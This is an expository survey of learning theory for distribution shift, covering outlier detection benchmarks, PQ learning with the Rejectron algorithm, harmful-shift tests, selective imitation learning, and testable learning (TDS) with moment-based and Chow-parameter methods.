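| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability, no auxiliary outliers | 59.0% | 80.3% |
| Outlier exposure | 9.7% | 19.5% |
| Altered pixels (Zhu and colleagues) | 11.4% | 18.9% |
| Averaged images, random weights | 4.0% | 12.6% |
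| Averaged images, adaptive weights | 1.9% | 8.5% |

Altering pixels gave no clear gain over outlier exposure here, although Zhu and colleagues report consistent gains in their own experiments. The averaging methods also used a different training loss from standard outlier exposure, so the synthetic images don't account for all of their advantage.

The differences are much smaller on a harder benchmark with 200 ImageNet classes as ID data and the other 800 as auxiliary outliers. Adaptive averaging missed 53.1% of outliers on average and outlier exposure 56.6%, while ODIN, a method that uses no auxiliary outliers, missed 58.2%. Outlier exposure was slightly better than adaptive averaging on outliers that resemble the ID classes, but both missed about 59% or 60% of them.

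## Abstaining on individual test inputs

Detecting outliers is often only a means of avoiding wrong predictions. A lung-scan classifier trained before 2019 has never seen COVID-19, but if it still labels COVID-19 scans "abnormal", it does not need to detect that they came from another distribution. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) therefore aims to avoid errors rather than to detect outliers. Its learner can label each test input 0 or 1 or abstain, and it sees unlabeled test inputs before deciding where to abstain.

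### PQ learning

In this model, called PQ learning, the learner receives n labelled inputs from the ID distribution P and n unlabeled inputs from the test distribution Q. Here Q covers all test inputs, familiar ones included, and not just the outliers. An unknown rule f from a hypothesis class H gives the correct label of every input, under both P and Q. The learner PQ learns H if, for every P, Q and f, enough data ensure with probability at least 1 − δ that

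Pr[it abstains on an input from P] + Pr[it accepts an input from Q and mislabels it] ≤ ε.

Errors are measured on Q because the learner makes its predictions there. Abstentions are measured on P because no useful limit on abstentions under Q can hold in general. If Q has nothing in common with P, abstaining on every test input may be the only safe choice. Some limit is still needed, because a learner could otherwise avoid all errors by never predicting.

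A learner's abstention rate on the test distribution Q is at most its rate on the ID distribution P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set. For example, if 10% of test inputs are of a new kind and the rest follow P, a learner that abstains on 1% of ID inputs abstains on at most 11% of test inputs.

The error rate is a share of all test inputs, including those on which the learner abstains. If the learner accepts only 2% of test inputs, an error rate of 1% means that half of its predictions are wrong.

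### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, looks for rules that fit the training data as well as its own classifier does but label many test inputs differently.

1. Train a classifier h from H that makes no errors on the training data.
2. Among the rules in H that agree with h on every training input, find the rule c that disagrees with h on the most test inputs still accepted.
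3. If c and h disagree on more than a fraction ε of the test sample, abstain wherever they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

Each repetition removes more than a fraction ε of the test sample, so there are fewer than 1/ε of them.

Suppose H contains the threshold rules on a line, which label x as 1 if it is at least t and as 0 otherwise. All training inputs lie between 0 and 1. The largest input with label 0 is 0.58, the smallest with label 1 is 0.63, and h uses t = 0.60. Let ε be 5%. Of 1,000 test inputs, 200 lie between 0.60 and 0.63, 60 between 0.58 and 0.60, and 300 near 5.

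In the first round, the threshold 0.63 fits the training data and disagrees with h on 200 test inputs, so Rejectron abstains between 0.60 and 0.63. In the second round, a threshold just above 0.58 disagrees with h on the other 60, so Rejectron also abstains between that threshold and 0.60. It then stops, because all thresholds that fit the training data give the same labels outside the gap from 0.58 to 0.63.

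The inputs near 5 are far from all the training data, but their label is certain, and Rejectron accepts them and correctly labels them 1. It rejects the input at 0.61, which looks ordinary but whose label the training data do not determine. An OOD detector would probably do the opposite, flagging 5 and accepting 0.61.

This depends on the hypothesis class. If H contained the rules that label an interval 1 and everything else 0, the interval might end at 1.2 or extend beyond 5, so Rejectron would abstain near 5.

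Goldwasser and colleagues also describe an unsupervised version, URejectron, which ignores the labels. It searches for two rules that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs. It works with any number of classes and any separately trained classifier, but it can abstain unnecessarily. In the threshold example, the rules with t = 2 and t = 10 both label every training input 0 but disagree at 5, so URejectron abstains there. It therefore behaves more like an outlier detector than Rejectron does.

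### The guarantee and its cost

Rejectron makes few errors because the true rule f is itself a candidate in step 2. If the accepted inputs that h mislabelled made up more than a fraction ε of the test sample, f would disagree with h on those inputs while agreeing with it on all the training data, so the algorithm could not have stopped.

It also rarely abstains on ID inputs. It never abstains on a training input, and h and fewer than 1/ε rules from H define the region where it abstains. Because this region is simple and contains no training inputs, its ID probability is at most about V/(nε), up to logarithmic factors, where V is the VC dimension of H. Setting this bound equal to ε gives a rate of order √(V/n) for both errors and abstentions.

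The constants in the theorem are large. With V = 10, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 inputs in each sample, it guarantees only that Rejectron abstains on at most 29% of ID inputs and mislabels at most 57% of test inputs. With 10 million inputs in each sample, the limits are 1.2% and 2.3%.

In ordinary supervised learning without label noise, the error falls much faster, in proportion to V/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no PQ learner can achieve this rate for every class. Suppose P gives 100 rare inputs a probability of 1 in 10,000 each and one common input the remaining 99%. Test inputs are spread evenly over the 100 rare ones, exactly one of which has the label 1. A sample of 10,000 ID inputs misses about 37 of them. If the one with label 1 is among those missed, the learner can either abstain on all 37, which make up 0.37% of ID inputs, or label them all 0 and be wrong on 1% of test inputs.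 If test inputs followed P, labelling them all 0 would give an error of only 0.01%. More unlabeled inputs would not help, because the difficulty remains even when the learner knows P and Q exactly.

However, the learner needs some unlabeled test inputs. Suppose H contains the intervals and every training label is 0. The true interval could then lie in any gap between training inputs. If P has a density, a learner that abstains in every gap will abstain on practically all new ID inputs. With unlabeled test inputs, the learner can limit its abstentions to the gaps where many of those inputs fall, much as unlabeled data made the outliers detectable in Garov and Chaudhuri's gap construction.

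The guarantee also holds against an adversary who sees the training data and h and then replaces any number of test inputs. If the adversary finds one input that h mislabels and repeats it thousands of times, the repetition leads Rejectron to abstain on it.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested this case with a simple form of URejectron that trains one classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. The training data were handwritten examples of eight lower-case letters. Half of each test set came from the same distribution, and the other half contained either capitals or slightly altered copies of letters that the letter classifier had misread. With a suitable threshold, the method had low error on both test sets and rarely abstained on ID letters. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain from training data alone, abstained on 46% of the test set with capitals. It abstained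 on 24% of the test set with altered copies, only slightly more than its 21% rate on ID letters.

### Computing the disagreements

Step 2 of Rejectron needs a subroutine that finds the rule in H with the fewest errors on any labelled dataset. Rejectron gives this subroutine n + 1 copies of each training input, labelled by h, and one copy of each test input still accepted, with the opposite of h's label. Misclassifying one training input therefore adds more errors than misclassifying all the test inputs. With 1,000 inputs in each sample, the dataset has about a million examples. Usually no rule in H fits all these labels, so the subroutine has to find the best rule despite arbitrary label noise, which can take impractically long even for simple classes.

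Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, show that a weaker subroutine, reliable agnostic learning, is enough. The labels may again be arbitrary, but the learner must almost completely avoid one kind of error, like a spam filter that hardly ever blocks legitimate mail. The learner's false-positive rate must be at most ε, and it may miss at most ε more positives than the best rule in H with no false positives. It must also solve the problem with the two labels swapped.

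The Slice-and-Dice algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier, then handles the inputs it labels 0 and those it labels 1 separately. For the inputs the classifier labels 0, the algorithm builds a dataset in which ID examples keep their true labels and every test input is labelled 1. A reliable learner then finds a region that contains many test inputs but almost no ID examples with true label 0. The algorithm abstains in that region and repeats the search. The true rule f has no false positives on this dataset, and it labels 1 exactly those test inputs that the classifier gets wrong, so the reliable learner can find another region to remove as long as many errors remain.

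The reduction also works in the other direction. Given data with noisy labels, one can use the examples labelled 0 as training data and those labelled 1 as unlabelled test inputs, then label an input 1 if the PQ learner abstains or predicts 1. A class is therefore PQ learnable in polynomial time exactly when it is reliably learnable in polynomial time.

This equivalence suggests that PQ learning is computationally harder than ordinary learning. Conjunctions, such as "features 1, 4 and 7 are all present", are easy to learn from ordinary labelled data. But an efficient PQ learner for conjunctions would give an efficient ordinary learner for DNF formulas, which join several conjunctions with "or". Researchers have been looking for an efficient DNF learner since Valiant's 1984 paper. The reduction works because each conjunction in a DNF formula has no false positives, and in a formula with s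 conjunctions, some conjunction covers at least 1/s of the positives. A reliable learner can therefore find a rule slightly better than guessing, and boosting can combine many such rules into an accurate one.

Parity rules, which check whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones, are easier. The learner labels an input if it is a sum (bit by bit, modulo 2) of training inputs, since the training labels determine the label of every such sum, and abstains otherwise. No efficient algorithm is known for learning parities with noisy labels, so PQ learning seems easier than learning with arbitrary noise. Efficient PQ learners exist for some structured training distributions. PQ learning is also equivalent to a form of TDS learning, which accepts or rejects whole test sets.

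### A fixed price for each abstention

Many users could say what an abstention costs them, such as the price of a second opinion from a doctor. In *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) assign a loss of 1 to each error and a fixed loss c < 1 to each abstention, counting only test inputs.

Abstaining whenever the training data leave the label undetermined can mean abstaining on every test input, even when P and Q are identical. In the interval example, every new input falls in a gap that might contain the true interval. But the interval can fit into only one gap. With 1,000 training and 1,000 test inputs from the same distribution, a gap is unlikely to contain more than about a dozen test inputs, so labelling every test input 0 causes few errors even in the worst case.

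Kalai and Kanade's method makes this comparison directly. It considers every rule in H that fits the training data, calculates the total cost on the test sample if that rule were the true one, and chooses the abstentions that minimize the largest of these costs. The calculation contains no unknown quantities. On average, the cost per test input is at most

c·(total variation distance between P and Q) + 2V·log₂(3n)/n.

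With V = 10 and 10,000 inputs in each sample, the second term is 0.03. If a tenth of the test inputs are of a new kind and the penalty for an abstention is 0.1, the total is at most 0.04.

This improves on the √(V/n) rate because the method does not have to limit abstentions on P. In the example with 100 rare inputs, P and Q hardly overlap, so the first term alone allows the learner to abstain on nearly every test input. A user who also wants few abstentions once the test distribution returns to normal still has reason to prefer the PQ criterion.

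### A test for harmful shifts

Rejectron's search for disagreement can also show whether a deployed classifier's input distribution has changed. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces a test based on this idea, the Detectron. The paper points out that Rejectron handles only two classes, needs a dataset that grows with the square of the training set's size, and does nothing to prevent overfitting. The Detectron handles several classes and gives each test input a small weight instead of copying the training data. It also stops training early if accuracy on held-out ID data falls.

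The Detectron trains a few new classifiers to match the training labels while disagreeing with the deployed classifier on a batch of test inputs. It repeats this with batches of fresh ID inputs, and reports a shift if disagreement is unusually easy to achieve on the test batch by comparison. A second version compares the entropy of the combined predictions, which measures their uncertainty. The table shows how often the tests detected a real shift at a false-alarm rate of 5% per batch. The last column gives the best result among seven other methods for each batch size.

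| Shift | Batch size | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to newly collected photographs | 10 | 37% | 35% | 33% |
| | 20 | 54% | 56% | 52% |
| | 50 | 83% | 92% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 10 | 97% | 97% | 42% |
| | 20 | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| | 50 | 96% | 100% | 89% |
| Heart patients in other health systems | 10 | 24% | 45% | 15% |
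| | 20 | 57% | 88% | 51% |
| | 50 | 82% | 100% | 98% |

The advantage is largest for the tissue slides, where ten inputs are nearly always enough. For the photographs, the differences at 10 and 20 inputs are within the standard errors of about five percentage points. The paper's theorem covers a version that measures disagreement on test inputs held out from training. With so few inputs, the Detectron trains on all of them, so its false-alarm rate depends on the comparison with ID batches rather than on the theorem.

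### Sequences of decisions

Each decision a robot or self-driving car makes affects the inputs it sees next. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) extend PQ learning to this setting, which they call selective imitation learning. The learner sees an expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only the situations in a test environment. For example, dashcam videos from a new city show where drivers went but not how they steered. The learner outputs a policy and a rule for when to stop. The policy should rarely stop in the training environment, and in the test environment it should do about as well as the expert until it stops.

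The algorithm SeqRejectron follows a main policy that fits the demonstrations and stops as soon as any of a few "validator" policies, which also fit them, would act differently. A small number of validators is enough, by a symmetry argument. If K + 1 policies are drawn at random from the same distribution, the chance that a particular one disagrees with the main policy strictly before all the others is at most 1/(K + 1). A minimax argument then gives a way to choose sets of K validators so that, for any policy that fits the demonstrations, including the expert's, the algorithm rarely stops later than the point where that policy would first act differently from the main one.

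For a finite class of N deterministic policies and n recordings from each environment, the stopping rate and the excess cost, as a fraction of the maximum possible cost, are both of order √(log N / n), up to logarithmic factors. Running Rejectron separately at each of T steps would require about T² times as many recordings, or 10,000 times as many for 100 steps. Policies that choose actions at random are harder to imitate. Even for a single decision, the number of demonstrations must grow as 1/ε³ instead of 1/ε².

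Goel and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated spacecraft landing, with 30 demonstrations in still air and 30 unlabeled recordings in wind. With a suitable threshold, the learner rarely handed over control in still air but often did in wind. They chose the validators with a heuristic, so the test does not directly confirm the theorem. The method also requires recordings of an expert already operating in the new environment.

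### If the true rule changes or lies outside the class

All these guarantees assume that training and test labels are related. In PQ learning, the true rule must stay the same and belong to H. Suppose P is uniform on [0, 1] and the true threshold moves from 0.6 to 0.4 after training, while the inputs keep the same distribution. A learner that has found the old threshold then mislabels 20% of test inputs and cannot detect the change from unlabeled data.

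The true rule can also stay the same but lie outside H. If the correct label is 1 between 0.6 and 2 but 0 everywhere else, a threshold rule fits all the training data between 0 and 1. Rejectron would accept the inputs near 5 and mislabel them all, because it assumes that the true rule is a threshold. A larger class is more likely to contain the true rule, but it leads to more abstentions because more rules fit the training data. If H contains every possible rule, the training data determine only the labels of the training inputs.

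Even a small departure from the assumption weakens the guarantees. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the best rule in H errs on up to a fraction η of both training and test inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that its test error rate and ID abstention rate both stay below √(η/8). For η = 1%, this is 3.5%. Similarly, if the best available policy departs from the expert's in 1% of episodes, SeqRejectron's error bound contains a term of about 10%, ignoring constants. The bound still applies if different experts provide the training and test recordings, but it is useful only if one policy in the class can imitate both closely.

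The model also assumes that every test input has a correct label. This is reasonable for a task in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023), where a classifier trained on the digits 0 to 5 must say whether digits from 0 to 9 are even or odd, since an 8 is unfamiliar but still even. But a picture of a truck has no correct label for a classifier of cats and dogs, so a guarantee of few wrong labels does not ensure that the classifier will abstain on it.

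## Accepting or rejecting a whole test set

A PQ learner decides input by input where to trust its classifier, and nobody knows an efficient way to do this even for conjunctions. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) instead let the learner either label every test input or reject the whole test set. They call this testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning.

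As in PQ learning, the learner receives labelled inputs from P and unlabelled inputs from the whole test distribution Q, and one rule f in the hypothesis class H gives the correct labels under both. A TDS learner for H has to meet two conditions:

- **Soundness.** For every Q, the probability that the learner accepts and its classifier errs on more than a fraction ε of inputs from Q is at most δ.
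- **Completeness.** If Q = P, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

A learner that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete, so only the combination is useful.

Testing whether P and Q are the same can take exponentially many samples in the dimension d. Suppose P is uniform over all strings of 100 bits and Q is uniform over a random half of them. Samples from the two look alike until strings start to repeat, which takes about 2⁵⁰ draws. A TDS learner doesn't have to detect this shift if it makes no difference to the rules in H. A halfspace, which labels inputs by which side of a flat boundary they fall on, gives nearly the same proportion of each label on a random half of the strings as on all of them.

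### The older discrepancy bounds

Domain adaptation is the study of how a classifier trained on one distribution performs on another. Its standard bounds use a discrepancy between P and Q. For a classifier h, one version is

disc(h) = maximum over f in H of { Pr_Q[h ≠ f] − Pr_P[h ≠ f] }.

Since the true rule is one of the candidates f, the test error of h is at most its error on P plus disc(h). In the earlier threshold example, h used the threshold 0.60, and 20% of test inputs lay between 0.60 and 0.63. If P is uniform on [0, 1], the rule with threshold 0.63 disagrees with h on 20% of test inputs but only 3% of ID inputs, so disc(h) is at least 17 percentage points.

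Unlabelled samples are enough to estimate disc(h), and the VC dimension of H determines how many are needed. A learner could therefore accept the test set whenever the estimate is small, but the maximum is hard to compute. On a line, the learner can try every threshold, but halfspaces can divide 1,000 points in 20 dimensions in about 7 × 10⁴¹ ways.

Computing the maximum is hard because it requires finding a rule that agrees with h on ID inputs and disagrees with it on test inputs, the same problem of conflicting labels that made Rejectron slow. A large number of candidates alone would not make the search hard, since linear programming quickly finds a halfspace that fits all the labels if one exists. According to Klivans and colleagues, all known algorithms for these distances take exponential time, even for halfspaces. Their own tests avoid computing the distance by relying on P being a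 convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian.

### Where near-optimal halfspaces disagree

Suppose P is a standard normal distribution in d dimensions and the true boundary passes through the origin. The true rule then depends only on a direction w, and the learner proceeds as follows.

1. Use the labelled data to find a direction v that is very likely to be within a small angle t of w.
2. Mark the disagreement region, which contains every input that some halfspace within angle t of v labels differently from v.
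3. Accept if only a small fraction of the test inputs, somewhat below ε, fall in this region. Otherwise, reject.

All the candidates, including the true rule, agree with v outside the region, so the test error is at most the probability of the region under Q, for any Q. Completeness only requires the learner to choose t small enough that the region has low probability under P.

In 100 dimensions, a typical input is 10 units from the origin. With t = 0.001 radians, the region consists roughly of inputs within 0.01 units of the boundary, which make up about 0.8% of P. With ε = 2%, a large test sample from P will pass. If 30% of the test inputs fall inside the region, the learner rejects the whole test set.

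As with Rejectron, distance from the training data does not matter in itself. If the whole test distribution shifts by 20 units in the direction v, the learner accepts, because all the candidate halfspaces give these inputs the same label.

However, the classifier must be far more accurate on P than the certificate requires. Two halfspaces at an angle of 0.001 radians disagree on only 0.03% of Gaussian inputs, so finding v takes on the order of 300,000 labelled inputs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

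The method fails for halfspaces whose boundary may be far from the origin. If the boundary is 10 units away in 100 dimensions, practically all training inputs have the same label, and the data do not show in which direction the boundary lies. The disagreement region then contains every input more than 10 units from the origin, which is about half of the probability mass of P. Shrinking this region would take exponentially many labelled inputs.

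### Comparing moments

In that case the learner can always predict the common label, as long as the test inputs do not extend far in any unexpected direction. It can check this with moments, which are averages of products of coordinates, such as x₁² or x₁x₂³.

Suppose a million training inputs all have the label 0. With 95% confidence, the label 1 has a probability below 3 in a million, so the boundary is at least 4.5 units from the origin. For a standard normal distribution, the average fourth power of the distance along any direction is 3. If the test inputs match P in all moments up to degree four, their average is also 3. At most 3/4.5⁴ ≈ 0.7% of them can then lie beyond the boundary, whatever its direction.

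Klivans and colleagues combine the two tests. If both labels occur often enough to locate the boundary, the learner uses the disagreement-region test. Otherwise, it compares moments up to a degree of order log(1/ε). The running time is d^O(log(1/ε)).

Moments also give a general method for other classes. The learner rejects if any moment of the test inputs up to degree 2k differs noticeably from the corresponding moment of P. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial p of degree k to the training labels by least squares and predicts 1 wherever p is above one half.

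This works if H has sandwiching polynomials. For every rule f in H, there must be polynomials L and U of degree at most k such that

L(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ U(x) for every x,

and the average of (U − L)² under P is small. Neither the learner nor the user has to know L and U.

For example, let P be uniform over strings of 100 yes/no features, coded 1 and 0, and let f be 1 when the first 50 features are all present. No training set of ordinary size contains a positive example. f lies between the constant 0 and the product x₁x₂···x₇, which averages 1/128, or 0.8%, under P. If the product has the same average on the test inputs, f is 1 on at most 0.8% of them, so always predicting 0 is safe. If many test inputs had all 50 features, the average would be higher and the learner would reject the test set. Since the learner doesn't know which features are relevant, it has to check the average of every product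 of up to seven features, about 17 billion in total.

The general proof uses the fact that f lies between L and U, which gives |p − f| ≤ |p − L| + (U − L) at every input. Hence

average of (p − f)² ≤ 2·average of (p − L)² + 2·average of (U − L)².

Both squares on the right are polynomials of degree at most 2k, so matching moments make their averages under Q close to those under P. Both averages are small under P, because L is close to f and p fits f at least about as well as L does. With labels 0 and 1, each wrong prediction contributes at least 1/4 to the left side, so few predictions can be wrong. A polynomial that is only close to f on average under P would not be enough, since it could be far from f where the test inputs lie.

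The table gives running times from the 2024 paper. The notation Õ hides logarithmic factors, and "uniform bits" means uniformly random strings of d bits.

| Rules | Training inputs | Must a rule fit perfectly? | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | Gaussian or other standardized log-concave distribution | No | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian | Yes | d^O(log(1/ε)) |
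| All halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform bits | No | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Intersections of k halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform bits | No | d^Õ(k⁶/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniform bits | No | d^O(log(s/ε)) |

For some classes, every algorithm needs an impractically large sample. When ε and δ are at most 0.1 and d is large, TDS learning of convex sets under a Gaussian takes at least 2^(0.04·d) training or test inputs, which is about a trillion at d = 1,000. Ordinary learning takes roughly 2^√d inputs for a fixed accuracy.

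The earlier example of points on a circle shows why. In high dimensions, a straight cut can separate any one of exponentially many random Gaussian points from all the others while removing almost no probability from P. If Q is uniform over such a collection of points, a sample of ordinary size looks Gaussian, so the learner must accept it to satisfy completeness. But a convex set could exclude any subset of the points, and the learner cannot tell which from the training labels.

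### What acceptance and rejection mean

Acceptance guarantees a low average error on Q, but individual inputs can still be mislabelled. If 100 of 10,000 test inputs come from patients with a disease absent from the training data, the classifier can mislabel all 100 and still meet a guarantee of at most 2% error. The guarantee covers only the distribution that produced the test sample, so a later change in that distribution requires a new test.

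Even with δ = 5%, more than 5% of certificates can be wrong. Suppose a company checks 100 test sets, of which 20 have no shift and 80 have a shift that pushes the error above ε. It can expect to accept at least 19 of the harmless sets and up to four of the harmful ones, so as many as 17% of its certificates may be wrong.

Rejection is evidence that Q differs from P, but it does not show that the predictions would have been wrong. Suppose a change of units doubles every coordinate of the test inputs. A halfspace through the origin gives 2x the same label as x, so the classifier is as accurate as before. But the second moments are four times as large, so the moment test rejects. The disagreement test accepts because its region depends only on the direction of each input.

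### Tolerating a small shift

Completeness guarantees acceptance only for test sets drawn from exactly P. Suppose a coordinate normally has mean 0 and variance 1, but a faulty sensor records it as 100 in 1% of test inputs. Its second moment rises from 1 to about 101 and the moment test rejects, although these inputs can add at most one percentage point to the error. A tolerant TDS learner must accept whenever the total variation distance between P and Q is at most some θ.

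Any PQ learner can be turned into a tolerant learner. Suppose the PQ learner abstains on at most a fraction η of ID inputs. If the distance between the ID and test distributions is at most θ, it abstains on at most a fraction η + θ of test inputs. The tolerant learner accepts the test set if the observed share of abstentions is within this limit, allowing for sampling error, and then labels every input. At worst, it mislabels all the inputs on which the PQ learner would have abstained.

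Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, give an algorithm for both problems. It needs only a small average gap U − L, without the square, and builds on a 2024 result for ordinary TDS learning. The idea is to compare Chow parameters, which are averages of the classifier's output h(x) multiplied by products of coordinates. The disagreement between h and f is

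h·(1 − f) + (1 − h)·f ≤ h·(1 − L) + (1 − h)·U,

and the average of the right side depends only on moments and Chow parameters.

Their algorithm removes the test inputs responsible for a mismatch:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled data by polynomial regression.
2. Among inputs with the same predicted label, search for a low-degree polynomial that is small on average over ID inputs but large over the test inputs still accepted.
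3. Flag the inputs with that predicted label where the polynomial's size exceeds a threshold. Choose the threshold so that the flagged region has at least R times as large a share of the test inputs as of the ID inputs, for a fixed R above 1.
4. Repeat until the search finds no such polynomial.

In the sensor example, the algorithm soon finds the bad readings by using the square of the faulty coordinate, and flagging them removes almost no ID inputs. In general, the algorithm flags at most about 1/R of ID inputs, because the flagged regions cannot contain more than the whole test distribution. If the distance between P and Q is at most θ and r is the flagged share of ID inputs, then R·r ≤ r + θ, so r is at most θ/(R − 1). The flagged share of test inputs is then at most Rθ/(R − 1). The tolerant learner accepts the test set if the observed share is at most slightly above this bound.

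When some rule in H is perfect, the error after acceptance is at most Rθ/(R − 1) + ε. For θ = 5%, the first term is 10% with R = 2 and 5.5% with R = 11. A larger R requires closer sandwiching polynomials, which usually have a higher degree and take longer to process. A larger R also multiplies the effect of label noise.

Used as a PQ learner, the algorithm reduces the running time for s-term DNF formulas from d^Õ(√s) to d^O(log² s), for uniform bits and constant error. The older problem of learning DNF formulas efficiently concerns arbitrary distributions, so this result doesn't solve it.

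The results also cover some neural networks. If the first layer has k units that each output yes or no according to a threshold, the network computes a function of k halfspaces, whatever the later layers do. For fixed k and ε, the running time is polynomial in d under any standardized log-concave training distribution. But the exponent in the bound grows doubly exponentially with k, so the bound doesn't help with networks of thousands of units.

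### From whole sets to single inputs

The fast algorithms all assume something about P. Without such assumptions, rejecting whole test sets is no easier than abstaining on single inputs, up to polynomial factors. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* by turning any TDS learner that works for every P into a PQ learner.

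If the TDS learner accepts, its classifier can label every input. If it tends to reject, its decisions contain information about how P and Q differ. Suppose it uses m test inputs, rejects samples from Q at least 2% of the time and rejects samples from P at most 1% of the time. If we replace m inputs from P one by one with inputs from Q, the acceptance probability falls by at least 1 percentage point in total, so at least one replacement lowers it by at least 1/m percentage points.

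If the other m − 1 inputs are fixed and any new input x is put in that position, the learner's decision to accept or reject gives a very weak clue about whether x came from P or Q. With the paper's guaranteed total of 0.003 and m = 10,000, the acceptance rates for the two kinds of input differ by only about 3 in 10 million.

Boosting combines many weak clues into a reliable decision. Ordinary boosting reweights the data and asks for a new clue each time, but here the TDS learner may accept the reweighted data. It then supplies a classifier that is accurate only under the new weights, and no further clue. Klivans and colleagues instead use a branching program, a network of nodes through which each input travels. At each node, a weak clue sends inputs that look like P one way and those that look like Q the other. A path ends in one of three situations:

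- Few ID inputs reach the node, so the PQ learner abstains there.
- Few test inputs reach the node, so any prediction is safe.
- The TDS learner accepts the inputs that reach the node, so its classifier labels them.

The program divides the inputs into regions without reweighting them, so a classifier that is accurate within its region stays accurate in the final result. The program has on the order of m²·log(1/ε) levels. For m = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, that is about 460 million before multiplying by the constant factor, so the reduction matters for theory but is not a practical algorithm.

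The known hardness of PQ learning therefore carries over to TDS learning. For arbitrary P, TDS learning of halfspaces to accuracy ε is at least as hard as ordinary learning of intersections of about 1/ε halfspaces. Whether intersections of even two halfspaces can be learned in polynomial time is a long-standing open question. The difficulty remains even with a margin, meaning that no input lies very close to the boundary. Conjunctions are halfspaces with a margin, so the earlier link to learning DNF formulas also applies to TDS learning.

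Unless these old problems turn out to be easy, efficient TDS learning of halfspaces needs an assumption on the training distribution. The Gaussian algorithms are consistent with this, because the reduction runs the TDS learner on parts of P, and part of a Gaussian is generally not a Gaussian.

### Asking for labels

Membership queries also avoid the hardness. Before seeing any test inputs, the learner may choose arbitrary points and ask for their labels. For a halfspace through the origin, it can query the labels of random Gaussian points, multiply each point by its label (1 or −1) and average the results. The average has approximately the same direction as w. The learner then labels only inputs far enough from the estimated boundary that the remaining error in direction does not affect their labels.

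If most ID inputs lie close to the boundary, this would leave too many unlabelled. Klivans and colleagues therefore first apply a Forster transform, a change of coordinates that spreads the data out so that a reasonable share of the inputs has a margin. The learner handles those inputs, removes them and repeats the procedure on the rest. This gives a polynomial-time PQ learner for halfspaces with no assumption on P or Q, and a TDS learner follows from it.

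The algorithm runs in polynomial time but is again impractical. With the paper's constants, each round uses more than a billion queries in 100 dimensions at ε = δ = 0.05. Each query also needs a label, which a computer program can provide if its output is the label, but a doctor cannot diagnose an image made of random pixel values.

### When no rule is perfect

In practice, labels are noisy and H rarely contains the true rule. Let opt be the lowest error on P of any rule in H, and let λ be the smallest sum of training error and test error that a single rule in H can achieve. In this agnostic case, the standard guarantee for a TDS learner that accepts is

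test error ≤ λ + opt + ε.

The user cannot calculate λ without test labels, and no learner can avoid a term of this kind. In the earlier example where the true threshold moves from 0.6 to 0.4, the input distribution stays the same. Completeness therefore requires the learner to accept the test set, and it mislabels 20% of the inputs. The guarantee still holds because λ is also 20%.

The standard guarantee is weak even without shift. The best rule then has the same error, opt, on training and test data, so λ = 2·opt and the bound becomes 3·opt + ε. If the best rule errs on 5% of inputs, an ordinary agnostic learner guarantees an error of about 5%, but the TDS guarantee allows 15%.

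Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, replaces this guarantee with a condition called shift multiaccuracy. For every rule f in H, the classifier h must satisfy

Pr_Q[h ≠ f] ≤ (error of f on the training distribution) + ε.

This condition involves no test labels. Let f be the rule that achieves λ. The test error of h is at most the test error of f plus the disagreement between h and f on Q. By the condition, that disagreement is at most the training error of f plus ε, so the test error of h is at most λ + ε, without the extra term opt.

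The classifier may have to be randomized. Suppose the training labels are fair coin flips and H contains only "always 0" and "always 1". Both have a training error of 50%, so a learner under the standard guarantee may choose "always 0". If all the test labels are 1, its test error is 100%, which equals λ + opt. A classifier that flips a coin for each input disagrees with each rule half the time, so it meets the new condition and has a test error of 50%, which equals λ.

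An algorithm can reach this benchmark in two stages. It first trains a classifier to satisfy the condition with P in place of Q, by running an agnostic learner repeatedly. It then compares Chow parameters to certify that the discrepancy is small. The known running times based on sandwiching polynomials therefore still apply.

The stronger guarantee also allows a proof that the problem is hard. When P = Q, a learner that meets the condition up to ε can be efficiently turned into an agnostic learner whose error is within about √ε of opt. Statistical query algorithms, which use only approximate averages over the data, need time d^Ω(1/e²) to agnostically learn halfspaces under a Gaussian to within e of opt. Setting e = √ε gives a lower bound of d^Ω(1/ε) for TDS learning, while the best known upper bound is d^Õ(1/ε²). No such bound followed from the old guarantee, because without shift, polynomial-time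 algorithms can already reach an error of 1.1·opt + ε, well below 3·opt.

Stavropoulos also shows that the amount of data the new version requires depends on the Rademacher complexity of H, which measures how well its rules can match random labels on m inputs from P. If this complexity is at most ε, a sample of order m times a polynomial in 1/ε is enough. If it is above a constant times ε at some large enough m, and H contains a constant rule and the opposite of each of its rules, every learner needs at least on the order of √m inputs. The two bounds can be far apart. For example, the lower bound may be only about a thousand inputs when a million suffice.

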